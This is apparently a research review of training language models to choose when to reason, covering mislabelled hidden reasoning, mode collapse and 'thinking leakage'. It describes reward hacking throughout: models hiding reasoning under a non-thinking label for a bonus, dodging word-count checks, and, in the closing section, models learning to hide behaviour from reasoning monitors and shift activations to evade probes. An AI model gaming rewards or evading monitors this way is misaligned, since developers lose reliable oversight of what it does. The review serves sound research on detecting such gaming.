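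One of Tu and colleagues' examples shows a milder case. The task is to rotate one complex number around another. AutoThink's final model solved it in 2,841 tokens in thinking mode and 1,013 in non-thinking mode, but the non-thinking response opened with "Okay, so I need to find the point", much as reasoning models begin their private reasoning. The original model, told to skip thinking, used 308 tokens and got it wrong. The 1,013-token response is arguably mislabelled as non-thinking, but it is correct and fairly short, so a designer who only wanted to save computation might be happy with it.

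Another test by Tu and colleagues suggests that the label came to mean little. They gave the final model some prompts that left it free to think and others in which the reasoning section was already closed.

| Model | Accuracy, free to think | Accuracy, thinking closed off | Tokens, free to think | Tokens, thinking closed off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AutoThink | 48.6% | 37.5% | 10,633 | 2,528 |
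| After AutoThink | 52.1% | 50.9% | 5,408 | 4,722 |

Closing off the reasoning section cut the original model's output by 76% and its accuracy by 11 percentage points. It cut the trained model's output by only 13% and its accuracy by about one point. Training may have made the model better at answering directly, but its answers were 4,722 tokens long, which suggests that much of the reasoning had moved into the solution. Tu and colleagues list this kind of reward hacking among the limitations of their method.

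### Teaching the two styles first

One defence, used by Thinkless, is to teach the model what each label means before any reward depends on it. A very large reasoning model wrote long answers to a set of questions, and a small mathematics model wrote short ones. Fang and colleagues trained Thinkless to imitate both, each after its own special token. In Gan and colleagues' tests, Thinkless's short answers averaged 402 tokens and contained the fewest signs of reasoning. Later training also penalises the model for drifting from this starting point, which may help keep the short answers short.

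The main drawback is the amount of imitation data required, which Gan and colleagues put at about two million examples, about 50 times the 40,000 problems used in the reinforcement learning stage. They also argue that imitation damages the model, citing its accuracy of only around 10% on AIME 2024 before reinforcement learning began.

That figure probably reflects the choice of mode more than lost ability. After imitating their largest dataset, Fang and colleagues' model had not yet learned when to use each mode, but it scored 31% on AIME 2024 when they made it think and 8% when they made it answer briefly.

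Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*. After their imitation stage, average accuracy was 7.4 points below that of an always-thinking model at 1.5 billion parameters, and 11.3 points below at 7 billion. On one benchmark, the smaller always-thinking model scored 80.4% and a never-thinking one 60.4%. The model that had imitated both styles skipped thinking on 42.4% of the questions. Skipping at random would give an expected score of 80.4 − 0.424 × 20 = 71.9%, and the model scored 72.3%. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. Starting from these models, AdaptThink and Thinkless both finished within 1.5 points of the always-thinking model's average accuracy and cut the number of tokens by about a third or more.

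Thinkless also rarely gave short answers on the hard problems that Gan and colleagues used. It answered none of the AIME 2024 problems in short mode, and no more than 5% of the problems on any of the five benchmarks, so its accurate labels saved little computation there. The labels matter more on easy questions. Fang and colleagues report that the model answered 87% of grade-school problems in short mode.

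### One length limit for every question

A cheaper defence is to limit how long a non-thinking answer may be. Gan and colleagues write that AdaptThink gives such answers a lower limit than thinking ones, and that the limit is the same for every question. (The reward formula that Zhang and colleagues published contains no such limit.)

A single token limit can't suit both easy and hard questions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 978 tokens on grade-school problems when it thought, and 2,190 tokens on AIME 2024 when it didn't. A limit of 2,500 tokens would leave room for a typical direct answer to a hard problem, but the model could also think through most easy problems within it. Lowering the limit to 900 would catch typical thinking on easy problems, but it would also penalize many answers to hard problems that the model gave without thinking.

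Zhang and colleagues checked their own models for hidden thinking by searching non-thinking answers for words such as "Wait". After training, the share of answers containing such words fell from 8.2% to 7.9% in the smaller model and rose from 0.9% to 4.2% in the model with 7 billion parameters. They call the increase slight, and it is small in absolute terms, but the share more than quadrupled. On a harder set of problems, Gan and colleagues found these words considerably more often in AdaptThink's answers than in their own model's.

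### A limit for each question

Gan and colleagues' own method, Thinking-Based Non-Thinking (TNT), sets the limit separately for each question. When the model thinks first, its response ends with a clean solution for the user. A direct answer should look much like that solution, so TNT uses the solution's length to estimate how long a direct answer needs to be.

During training the model writes several answers to each question. The program takes those labelled as thinking, averages the lengths of their solution parts, and doubles the result to allow for ordinary variation. That is the limit for non-thinking answers to the same question. If all the answers were non-thinking, the limit is 1,000 tokens. The rewards are then:

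| Answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Non-thinking, within the limit | 2 | −1 |
| Non-thinking, over the limit | −2 | −2 |

One of the paper's examples asks for a continued fraction to be simplified. The original model reasoned for 1,342 tokens and then wrote a 479-token solution. If solutions to this question averaged 479 tokens, the limit would be 958. TNT's direct answer took 579 tokens, so it would earn a reward of 2. The original model's reasoning would exceed the limit and earn −2 if it were labeled as non-thinking.

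Mislabelling now increases the average reward only if the reasoning usually stays within the length limit. Suppose again that thinking gives the right answer 90% of the time, so correctly labelled reasoning earns 0.9 on average. Assume also that long and short reasoning are equally accurate. If mislabelled reasoning is over the limit with probability x, it earns 1.7(1 − x) − 2x on average. This exceeds 0.9 only if x is below about 0.22, so the model would have to stay within the limit nearly four times in five.

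The next table shows Gan and colleagues' results for the model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy and token counts are averages over five sets of mathematics problems, including AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and Olympiad.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Tokens per non-thinking answer | Non-thinking share, AIME 2024 | Non-thinking share, Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.0% | 12,736 | – | 0% | 0% |
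| Thinkless | 36.1% | 8,373 | 402 | 0% | 2.8% |
| AdaptThink | 36.1% | 5,104 | 2,281 | 44.2% | 72.3% |
| AutoThink, final stage | 40.0% | 6,352 | 2,570 | 13.3% | 46.8% |
| TNT | 41.0% | 5,893 | 837 | 1.7% | 20.7% |

TNT was the most accurate, and its direct answers were by far the shortest among the models that gave them reasonably often. AdaptThink used fewer tokens overall but was less accurate. On graduate-level science questions, which none of the training covered, TNT used half as many tokens as the original model and lost one point of accuracy, while AdaptThink did not reduce token use.

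The best evidence for the limit comes from an ablation, which means removing one part of a method to see what it contributes. The researchers trained the same model without the limit, using AutoThink's basic rewards of 1, 0, 2 and −1, and counted how many non-thinking answers contained words typical of reasoning.

| Training step | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9% | 0% |
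| 300 | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| 500 | 94.2% | 5.1% |

Since only the limit differs, this is strong evidence that the limit curbs mislabelled responses. The comparison also shows that these responses can stay rare for hundreds of steps and then dominate, so a developer who stopped checking at step 300 would have missed most of them.

### How much did skipping the thinking save?

Gan and colleagues report that TNT cut the original model's token use by 46.2%. But the averages they report fell from 12,736 tokens to 5,893, a cut of 53.7%. They may have reported the share of tokens that remained, which is 46.3%.

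Little of this saving came from choosing the non-thinking mode, at least on the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, TNT's answers averaged 8,537 tokens, down from 16,865 for the original model, and its thinking answers alone averaged 8,633. If TNT had thought about every question, at the average length of its thinking answers, it would have kept about 99% of the saving. By the same calculation, direct answers account for about 16% of the saving on the Olympiad problems, where TNT answered a fifth of the questions directly.

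The rest came from shorter thinking, which TNT doesn't reward. A likely cause is the training limit of about 16,000 tokens per answer, which is less than the original model's average on AIME 2024. A model that reaches the limit before giving an answer gets no reward. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model with plain GRPO, without any non-thinking answers. On one benchmark, its answers shortened from about 4,900 tokens to 3,500 because it learned to stay within the limit.

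The choice of mode matters more in a larger model. The 7-billion-parameter TNT model answered 58% of one set of problems directly, and those answers account for about 38% of the saving there. Direct answers might also matter more on easy questions, where skipping the thinking should help most, but Gan and colleagues left out two common benchmarks, including the grade-school one, as too simple.

If most of the benefit comes from shorter thinking, a designer could drop the second mode and just train the model to think more briefly. Gan and colleagues compared TNT with two methods that do this, including ThinkPrune. The ThinkPrune version that used the fewest tokens needed 4,625 per answer and was 35.6% accurate, while TNT used 5,893 and was 41.0% accurate. So TNT seems to do more than shorten thinking, though differences in training data and length may explain part of the accuracy gap.

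### Counting "Wait"

Much of the evidence on mislabelled responses depends on counting words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Double-Check". These counts can overestimate or underestimate how much a model deliberates. A direct solution may include a quick check of the result, and Tu and colleagues found that words for checking were slightly more common in AutoThink's non-thinking answers than in its thinking ones. A model can also compare two approaches and correct a mistake without using any of the listed words.

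Training can change how often a model uses words that introduce reflection. *AdapThink* (2025), a separate method from Zhang and colleagues' *AdaptThink*, does this deliberately, with a reward that adjusts the model's preference for such words. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving no reward to non-thinking answers that contain signs of thinking. If the program detected those signs by looking for certain words, the model could keep the reward by reasoning in other words, and counting the original words would no longer reveal the problem.

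TNT's rewards depend on length, not on particular words, so they don't directly discourage the model from using "Wait". This makes the low count more credible, as do the short answers. Measuring activity inside the network would be a useful further check because it wouldn't depend on which words the model uses.

### A limit that the model helps to set

TNT's limit on non-thinking answers depends on the length of the solutions the model writes after thinking, so longer solutions would raise the limit. The model has little incentive to pad them, because GRPO credits each answer only with its own reward, and padding a thinking answer doesn't increase that reward. If the padding spared some non-thinking answers to the same question a penalty, it would raise the group's average reward, and the padded answer would score worse by comparison. But nothing in the rewards keeps solutions short, so the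 limit could drift upwards if they grew longer for some other reason.

The limit also assumes that the solution part contains no thinking. Zhang and colleagues' figures support this for the larger of the two original models. On questions that AdaptThink later answered directly, that model's solutions after thinking averaged 321 tokens and AdaptThink's direct answers 341, and fewer than 1% of either contained words typical of reasoning. For the smaller model, 9.5% of the solutions contained such words. The smaller model's solutions averaged 1,799 tokens, compared with 665 for direct answers, perhaps because a few were extremely long. Doubling 1,799 gives a limit of about 3,600 tokens, which is more than five times the length of the average direct answer and leaves room for a good deal of hidden reasoning. But TNT's direct answers with the same small model averaged only 837 tokens, so it apparently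 used little of that room.

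## A model that chooses among three levels of reasoning

Mode collapse can happen without any mislabelled responses. A mode with a small advantage gets reinforced, so the model uses it more, which leads to more reinforcement, until the other modes disappear. (Some papers, including *ROAM-GRPO* (2026), also use the term for a model whose answers to a question all become alike.)

Gaming raises the measured reward, whereas a collapsed model may get less reward than it could because it no longer tries the mode that would score better on some questions. But heavy use of one mode can also be gaming. *Ares* (2026) trains a router to set a software agent's reasoning effort at each step, with a penalty for that effort. The reward is designed to keep the router from avoiding further penalties by choosing low effort and failing hard tasks quickly.

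### How a small advantage takes over

Suppose a model answers easy questions correctly in either mode, and direct answers earn a small bonus. If p is the share of direct answers in a group, the original GRPO gives these scores, whatever the size of the bonus:

direct answer: √((1 − p)/p)

thinking answer: −√(p/(1 − p))

With a step size of 1, each update then raises the log-odds of answering directly, ln(p/(1 − p)), by √(p(1 − p)). The table starts from an even split.

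| Updates | Direct answers | Score, direct | Score, thinking | Chance that all eight answers are direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 62% | +0.78 | −1.28 | 2% |
| 2 | 73% | +0.61 | −1.64 | 8% |
| 4 | 86% | +0.40 | −2.49 | 30% |
| 8 | 95% | +0.23 | −4.44 | 67% |

GRPO penalises each use of thinking more heavily as thinking becomes rarer. These scores are for a group with the average mix of answers, but real groups vary. When all eight answers in a group are direct and correct, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing about thinking from that group.

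The designer wanted the model to think less on easy questions. But the same network answers the hard questions, so the tendency to think less is likely to spread to them, and a model that hardly ever thinks will have few examples to learn from in which thinking helped.

Practice can strengthen this effect. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) studies networks that divide their work among specialised parts called experts. An expert that gets more work learns faster, and so gets still more work. In a simplified model with two experts, even a tiny early lead results in one expert doing all the work.

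### Three modes at different prices

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think: Adaptive Reasoning for Test-Time Compute Allocation*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to begin each response with "NoThink", "Short" or "Long". If L is the number of tokens after that word, a correct answer earns:

NoThink: 1.3 × 0.99984^L

Short: 1.2 × 0.99994^L

Long: 1.0

A wrong answer earns a reward of 0, and a response without a mode word earns −0.5. Among correct answers of the same length, NoThink earns the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, Short from there to about 3,000, and Long beyond that. In training, a NoThink answer longer than 1,024 tokens also counts as wrong, as does a Short answer longer than 3,000.

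The best mode for a question also depends on how much reasoning improves accuracy. Suppose NoThink takes 300 tokens and Short takes 1,500. With some invented accuracies, the average rewards would be:

| Question | NoThink | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% right, earns 1.18 | 97% right, earns 1.06 | 98% right, earns 0.98 |
| Medium | 70% right, earns 0.87 | 90% right, earns 0.99 | 92% right, earns 0.92 |
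| Hard | 40% right, earns 0.50 | 65% right, earns 0.71 | 90% right, earns 0.90 |

Each mode wins on one kind of question. Like AdaptThink, the method leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

The original model never writes a mode word unprompted, so for the first 45 of 90 training steps, the researchers forced six of the eight answers to each question into a mode, two for each of the three modes, and left the other two free. Mode words first appeared in the free answers around step 20.

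### Favouring neglected modes

To keep all three modes in use, Kassenaar and colleagues adjust each answer's score after subtracting the group's mean:

adjusted score = score + (1/3 − f)

Here f is the share of freely chosen answers that use the same mode. The order matters because a penalty on Long, for example, would cancel out in a group of eight Long answers if it were applied before the subtraction.

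Increases apply only to correct answers and reductions only to wrong ones. If the model uses NoThink 10% of the time and Short 60%, a correct NoThink answer gains 0.23 and a wrong Short answer loses 0.27. Wrong Long answers are exempt from the reduction because the model uses Long for the hardest questions, and a penalty might lead it to choose another level for them.

The correction therefore never penalises a correct answer, although the rewards still can. If half of a group earns 1.25 with NoThink and the other half earns 1.0 with Long, the mean reward is 1.125, so the correct Long answers score 1.0 − 1.125 = −0.125.

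These exceptions also mean that the correction would be zero if every answer were Long, since there would be no correct brief answers to favour. The correction can therefore slow a collapse onto Long but can't reverse a complete one.

In *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026), a penalty for uneven use kept both experts of a digit-recognition network in use and restored its accuracy. But an even split doesn't show that a model sorts questions well, because picking modes at random would also produce one.

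### What the three modes saved

By step 90, the model chose NoThink for 20% of training answers, Short for 32% and Long for 47%. NoThink was most common on the easiest of five difficulty levels and Long on the hardest, though the model never saw these levels in training. NoThink and Short became more accurate than Long, presumably because the model used them on easier questions.

The incentives for this split were removed before the end of the run. From step 60, every correct answer earned 1 regardless of mode or length, and the balance correction faded to zero by step 85. But this was a short test of whether the split would last without incentives. Long has no cap of its own, which can only help it once the rewards are equal, so the model might have drifted towards Long in a longer run.

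The researchers tested the model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems like those it was trained on, and on easier and harder problems from other sources.

| Test | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, three modes | Tokens, original | Tokens, three modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 83.1% | 78.1% | 1,930 | 459 |
| MATH-500 | 79.6% | 78.2% | 4,796 | 2,811 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 24.8% | 24.9% | 12,266 | 10,716 |

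On MATH-500, the model cut its output length by 41% and lost 1.4 points of accuracy. A model trained the same way but only in Long mode scored 80.2% with 4,507 tokens, and one trained only in Short mode scored 72.7% with 2,030. Randomly splitting the questions between these two models to match the three-mode model's average length would give about 75.1%. Choosing the mode for each question therefore added about three points.

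The five-point drop in accuracy makes the 76% saving on grade-school problems less impressive. The model apparently reasoned too little on some of them. Kassenaar and colleagues infer from the response lengths that it used NoThink for nearly all of these problems, but they did not record its choices on this test.

### A task with nothing to sort

An earlier attempt with only two modes, Short and Long, failed on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In every configuration, the model collapsed onto one mode within 30 to 50 steps. It chose Long when there was no premium for Short, and Short when the premium was too large. Neither intermediate premiums nor a stronger balance correction kept both modes in use.

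Extra reasoning hardly helped at either of Countdown's two difficulty levels. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens, and using more did not help the model solve the problems it got wrong. Long was worth its extra length on almost no questions, so there was no reason to vary the level of reasoning from one question to the next.

The labels also stopped matching the model's behaviour. Even when the model chose Short most often, its Short answers averaged about 1,000 tokens, the same as its Long answers. Since correct solutions were short anyway, a large premium could reward the model for writing the word "Short" without making it reason less.

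Kassenaar and colleagues credit the hard caps with solving this problem. But they also changed the task and added a third mode, and they compared their model with single-mode models, not with a three-mode model without caps. When they used a cap to make the two modes differ in length on Countdown, accuracy remained nearly identical, so the cap didn't make the longer reasoning useful.

### Separate credit for the mode token

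Another remedy is to train the token that chooses the mode separately from the rest of the answer. Wang and colleagues do this in AdaThinking-E, for models that answer questions about charts and other documents. When they used ordinary GRPO, the model soon answered everything without thinking. They blame the way GRPO spreads an answer's reward over its tokens, which gives each token of a short answer more credit than each token of a long one.

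In their method, the answer's tokens earn reward for correctness and format, while the mode token's reward depends on how uncertain the model is between the modes. Uncertainty, H, is 1 when both modes are equally likely and 0 when the model is sure. Leaving out a term that ensures the first token is a mode token, the reward is:

w × [ (1 − α)H + α(1 − H) ]

α rises from near 0 to near 1 during training, so the model first earns reward for trying both modes and later for settling on one. The weight w favours the mode that gets more answers right.

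The researchers compared different versions on ChartQA, a fairly easy test, and the harder OCR-Reasoning.

| What the mode token is rewarded for | Thinking, ChartQA | Accuracy, ChartQA | Thinking, OCR-Reasoning | Accuracy, OCR-Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 9.2% | 87.6% | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| Uncertainty throughout | 75.6% | 88.1% | 48.4% | 23.7% |
| Certainty throughout | 0% | 87.8% | 0% | 18.7% |
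| Uncertainty, then certainty | 24.3% | 89.1% | 61.9% | 26.5% |

Only the schedule produced a sensible pattern. Rewarding certainty from the start made the model collapse completely into one mode, probably because it already preferred direct answers and the reward entrenched that preference. Rewarding uncertainty throughout kept both modes but made the model think more on the easier test.

Wang and colleagues say that their model discovers when to think without human bias, but they built sensible preferences of their own into the weight w. Its rules favour thinking when both modes do badly and, in most cases, direct answers when both do reasonably well.

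Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, use reinforcement learning to train only the mode token. Like AdaptThink, their method starts half of the training answers in each mode. They estimate that it needs about 2% of AdaptThink's computation, but AdaptThink is more accurate on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Their training made an 8-billion-parameter model better at choosing modes, although its average accuracy on mathematics fell from 63.8% to 62.0%. The model thought on 44.8% of questions after training, down from 57.3%. Choosing modes at random with the same frequencies would have given about 63.3% accuracy before training and 58.1% after it, so the model's advantage over random choice grew from half a point to nearly four points. Like the three-mode model, this method needs questions of varied difficulty, because it compares each mode's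 success on a question with that mode's average over other questions.

### Protecting correct long answers

Xu and colleagues change the training signals for whole answers as well as for the mode token. When correct short answers earn a bonus, GRPO can give correct long answers a negative score. To avoid this, Xu and colleagues calculate scores from correctness alone, then add a small bonus to correct short answers. If every answer in a group is correct, the long ones score 0 and the short ones get the bonus. Long answers may still become less common, since making short answers more likely makes long ones less likely, but training no longer directly penalises the correct ones.

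GRPO normally divides each answer's influence by its number of tokens, so a token in a 500-token answer counts 40 times as much as one in a 20,000-token answer. Xu and colleagues prefer a setting that reduces this ratio to about 4.4. They also give the mode token extra weight. At the ordinary weight of 1, the balance between modes hardly changed during training, but at a weight of 10 the model learned when to think. Larger weights made it think about problems it could have solved directly.

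The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model was 3.7 points more accurate than an always-thinking model and used 40.6% fewer tokens. It skipped thinking on 69.8% of MATH-500 problems but only 3.7% of AIME 2024 problems, so it had clearly not collapsed into a single mode. Choosing modes may explain less of the accuracy gain than it seems to, because the always-thinking model was trained only by imitation, without reinforcement learning. In Kassenaar and colleagues' experiment, where the Long-only model had the same reinforcement learning as the three-mode model, the three-mode model scored two points lower on MATH-500.

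### What a cap guarantees

None of these remedies controls what a model does after it has chosen a mode. Kassenaar and colleagues' caps come closest, but they restrict only length. A NoThink answer may contain 700 tokens of step-by-step reasoning, including second thoughts, and receive the same reward as a plain 700-token solution. The researchers acknowledge that the model may still think briefly in NoThink mode. Like any single limit, the cap also leaves the most room for reasoning on easy questions.

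Answers can also exceed the training cap once it is removed. In Kassenaar and colleagues' tests, which had no caps, the model trained only in NoThink mode averaged 1,096 tokens on MATH-500 and 3,768 on the AIME problems, more than three times its training limit. The three-mode model would probably send most of those problems to Long, but the NoThink label alone did not keep answers short on hard problems.

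A developer can enforce the cap when the model is in use by cutting answers off, though this loses some that would have been correct. NoThink can therefore reliably limit computation, which is enough if the purpose is to save it. But NoThink isn't a different way of deciding, because within the limit the model can reason just as it does in the other modes.

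## Training with thinking switched off, and its return

AdaptThink's "non-thinking" answers stayed long even without a bonus for the label. A model can also start reasoning under a non-thinking label it doesn't choose. Developers sometimes train hybrid models with thinking switched off, hoping for better answers that are still quick. With Qwen3 models, the software switches thinking off by adding an empty, closed thinking block to the prompt, so the model starts writing where its reasoning would normally have ended.

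Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models with thinking switched off, using GRPO and mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, whatever its length or style. They then tested the models on 90 AIME problems, generating two answers to each. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.17 to 0.43. Its answers grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and expressions such as "wait" and "let me check" increased from 1.3 per answer to 13.0.

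The original model already scored 0.74 on these problems in thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues argue that most of the improvement is thinking leakage, meaning that training in non-thinking mode brings back reasoning the model could already do in thinking mode. But a new skill that looks like thinking could also produce longer answers and more reconsidering, so the researchers needed ways to identify the mode that don't rely on answer length or a list of words.

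### Two measures of the actual mode

The think win rate uses the original model, with its weights frozen, to score text. The frozen model reads an answer twice, once after a thinking prompt and once after a non-thinking prompt, and the score is the average difference in log-probability per token:

score(y) = (1/n) Σ [ log P(yₜ | thinking prompt, earlier tokens) − log P(yₜ | non-thinking prompt, earlier tokens) ]

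Here n is the number of tokens in answer y, and yₜ is the token at position t. A higher score means the answer reads more like the original model's thinking. The think win rate is the probability that an answer from the trained model scores higher than a non-thinking answer from the original model. It is 50% before training by definition, and text from the original model's thinking blocks reaches 100%.

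The activation shift looks inside the network. Each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next layer. Zhu and colleagues gave the original model a fixed set of texts after each prompt and recorded how the average activations at a middle layer differed. Call this difference v. They then gave the trained model the same texts after the non-thinking prompt, and recorded how far training had moved the activations. Call that movement d. The activation shift is

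α = (d · v) / (v · v)

If a layer had only two activations, with v = (4, 2) and d = (3, −1), α would be (12 − 2)/(16 + 4) = 0.5. Training would then have covered half the distance to thinking mode along v. Because the texts are the same throughout, a change in what the model writes can't affect α.

| | 8 billion parameters | 4 billion | 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer, before and after | 2,700 → 7,200 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,500 → 4,700 |
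| Reflection words per answer, before and after | 1.3 → 13.0 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.2 → 3.3 |
| Think win rate after training | 94% | 86% | 84% |
| Activation shift after training | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

All four measures moved towards thinking in all three models, and furthest in the largest. None of the models reached the levels of the originals in thinking mode, which write 16,000 to 18,000 tokens and about 120 to 130 reflection words per answer. The largest model's activations also moved about as far in other directions (0.58 of the length of v) as they did towards thinking, so α leaves out much of what training changed.

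### Amplifying the change

If training mostly brings back thinking mode, exaggerating the effect of training should bring back more of that mode. Zhu and colleagues subtracted the 8-billion-parameter model's original weights from its trained weights, multiplied the difference by a factor c, and added the result to the original weights. Setting c = 1 gives the trained model.

At c = 3, accuracy reached 0.72, close to the 0.74 of thinking mode, and no version beat thinking mode. This is rather weak evidence that thinking mode's accuracy is a ceiling. At c = 3, 18% of the answers hit the 32,000-token limit before finishing, and with larger factors the model began to break down. The researchers also tried the factors on the same 90 problems for which they report results, so 0.72 is the best of several attempts.

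More convincing evidence is that the amplified models began to write the marker that closes a thinking block, although the prompt had already closed the block and the marker didn't affect the reward. The original model never wrote it in 1,260 non-thinking answers, but at c = 3 it appeared in 51% of answers. Across all the amplified versions, 443 answers contained the marker, each exactly once. Its median position was 91% of the way through the answer, about where thinking ends in thinking mode (median 92%). The trained model itself didn't write the marker, so this behavior shows what the change in weights leads to when exaggerated.

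### Exchanging part of the activations

To test the trained model itself, Zhu and colleagues looked for eight directions in each layer that best separate the two modes, using only the original model and training problems. While the trained model wrote its answers, the original model read the same tokens. At nearly every layer, the researchers replaced the trained model's activations along that layer's eight directions with the original model's and left the rest unchanged.

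Without the exchange, the trained model got 74 of 180 answers right and the original got 34. When the researchers gave the trained model the original's values, it got 44 right, losing 30 of its 40 extra correct answers. They also ran the exchange the other way, giving the original model the trained model's values.

| Eight directions exchanged in each layer | Gain removed from the trained model | Gain passed to the original model |
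|---|---|---|
| Those that separate the two modes | 75% | 50% |
| Those along which activations vary most in general | 22% | 25% |
| Random ones | −3% | 10% |

Zhu and colleagues chose the number of directions and the main comparison (75% against 22%) before they saw any AIME results, which makes the result harder to attribute to a lucky choice. The percentages are still rough, because each correct answer adds 2.5 percentage points.

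### The heads that read the off switch

The empty block can influence an answer only through attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,152 of them, and about nine in ten give the block less than 1% of their attention. Preventing the 58 heads that attend most to the block from reading it shifted the original model's activations by 0.78, compared with 0.03 for 58 random heads. A small group of heads is therefore mostly responsible for keeping the model out of thinking mode.

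Zhu and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the original model's heads with those of the trained model's heads, one head at a time. Replacing a single head's output produced a shift 44% as large as the whole effect of training. This isn't a share of the total, because the effects of separate heads don't add up to 100%. That head was one of those that attended most to the empty block, so training seems to have changed the model partly by changing how it responds to the block that switches thinking off. The test measured activations on fixed texts, so it doesn't show how much accuracy depends on those heads.

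### A second audit

Zhu and colleagues used one model family and one training method. They cite work in which even random rewards produced most of the usual gain on Qwen models, so results from this family may not carry over to others.

In a broader study, *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) tested two Qwen3 models and MiniCPM4.1-8B on 120 competition problems, generating 16 answers to each. They trained the models in non-thinking mode by GRPO, by imitation of written reasoning, or by learning from a frozen copy of the model. In nine trained versions whose accuracy had improved and whose activations had shifted towards thinking, they subtracted that shift as the model wrote. This removed between 42% and 79% of the accuracy gain, and about half for GRPO.

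Two other versions had become less accurate in training and had moved away from thinking. Subtracting that movement from their activations made them more accurate, which suggests that subtraction does not simply damage a network. Pushes of the same size in a random direction changed almost nothing.

The remaining gain could include real improvement. When Zhu and colleagues pushed the original model halfway towards thinking, it used about as many reflection words as the trained model (12.4 per answer), but its accuracy was only 0.29, compared with 0.43 for the trained model. So training did more than turn thinking partly back on, and may have taught the model to reason more efficiently. Liu and Honavar make a similar point about their GRPO runs, where the model had to finish within 8,192 tokens. They also caution that their method uses only one direction, so the remaining gain may include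 leakage it can't detect. Both studies used only competition mathematics, where written reasoning helps a great deal. Leakage may be smaller in tasks where written reasoning helps less.

### Why rewarding correct answers brings thinking back

The simplest explanation is that reasoning helps a model get answers right, so a reward for being right reinforces it.

Zhu and colleagues looked for this in the training signal. They had the original 8-billion-parameter model answer 256 training questions 20 times each in non-thinking mode and split the answers into groups of five, as in training. Correct answers read more like thinking than wrong answers to the same question. The difference in think win rate was 5.9 points in groups with one correct answer and about 2 points in the others. GRPO also favours correct answers that are rare in their group, which tend to come from harder questions and read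 most like thinking.

These differences are small, but training applies them repeatedly. A single update based on the real scores raised the activation shift by 0.0075. When the researchers shuffled the scores within each group, the shift fell by 0.0022, so the movement towards thinking depends on which answers get credit. They tested only the first update, and the signal may change as the model does. A slight advantage can grow with training, as in mode collapse, but here the behaviour changes under the same label.

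### Is this reward gaming?

There was no reward for switching that the model could exploit. The model didn't choose its label, and it earned its reward by getting more answers right, as the researchers intended. If accuracy was their only goal, the model wasn't gaming the reward.

But people switch thinking off to save time and money, so suppose the true reward is accuracy minus a penalty for each token. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 0.26 in accuracy and wrote 4,500 more tokens per answer. If saving a thousand tokens is worth more to a user than about 0.06 of a correct answer, training raised the measured reward and lowered the true one, which meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable reward. A user who cares less about tokens is better off after training, and the model still uses less than half as many tokens as it would in thinking mode.

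In either case, the switch has lost some of its control over the model's behaviour, so a user who turns thinking off still gets some of it. A developer who compares training methods by their non-thinking accuracy may also pick the method that brings back the most thinking, and mistakenly conclude that it taught the model something new.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that hybrid models separate their thinking and non-thinking modes only partly to begin with, and that a different training recipe can separate them more cleanly. The recipe teaches reasoning first and both modes afterwards, and takes the thinking and non-thinking examples from different questions. Compared with standard training, it cut non-thinking answers on MATH-500 from 1,085 tokens to 585, and the total number of reflection words, such as "wait", from 5,917 to 522, without losing accuracy in either mode. *Path-Lock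 Expert* (2026) separates the modes in the network's architecture. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this reduced reflection words from 6.01 per non-thinking answer to 0.35, while accuracy rose from 35.3% to 44.7%. Non-thinking answers can apparently improve without reflection words coming back, though the model may be reasoning with different words.

### Could these measures check a mode?

Both measures have advantages over length caps and word counts as checks. The think win rate can still be high when a model avoids the word "wait" or gives a short answer.

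These measures work better for a whole model than for a single answer. In Zhu and colleagues' training questions, the think win rate was 57.8% for correct answers from groups with one success and 40.5% for those from groups with four, although the same untrained model wrote them all in non-thinking mode. A single threshold would therefore flag more answers to hard questions, and a single length cap has the same problem. Comparing each answer with the original model's direct answers to the same question would be fairer.

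The activation shift has a different limitation, which is that it measures movement along only one direction. Exchanging that direction alone removed 22% of the gain, while exchanging all eight removed 75%. A model could therefore score fairly low on α even if much of its accuracy still came from leaked thinking.

### Putting the measures into the reward

A developer who can measure leakage will be tempted to penalise it. Adding α to a GRPO reward would have no effect, because α is the same for every answer from a given version of the model and would cancel out within each group. The developer would need a score for each answer, such as the frozen model's score or the output of a probe (a small classifier that reads activations as the model writes). Training would then favour whatever lowers that score, whether or not it reduces leakage.

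The evidence from other uses of monitors is discouraging. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites two findings from 2025. The first is that penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning can leave the behaviour in place and teach the model to hide it. The second is that models can learn to shift their activations to avoid a probe when the probe supplies most of the reward.

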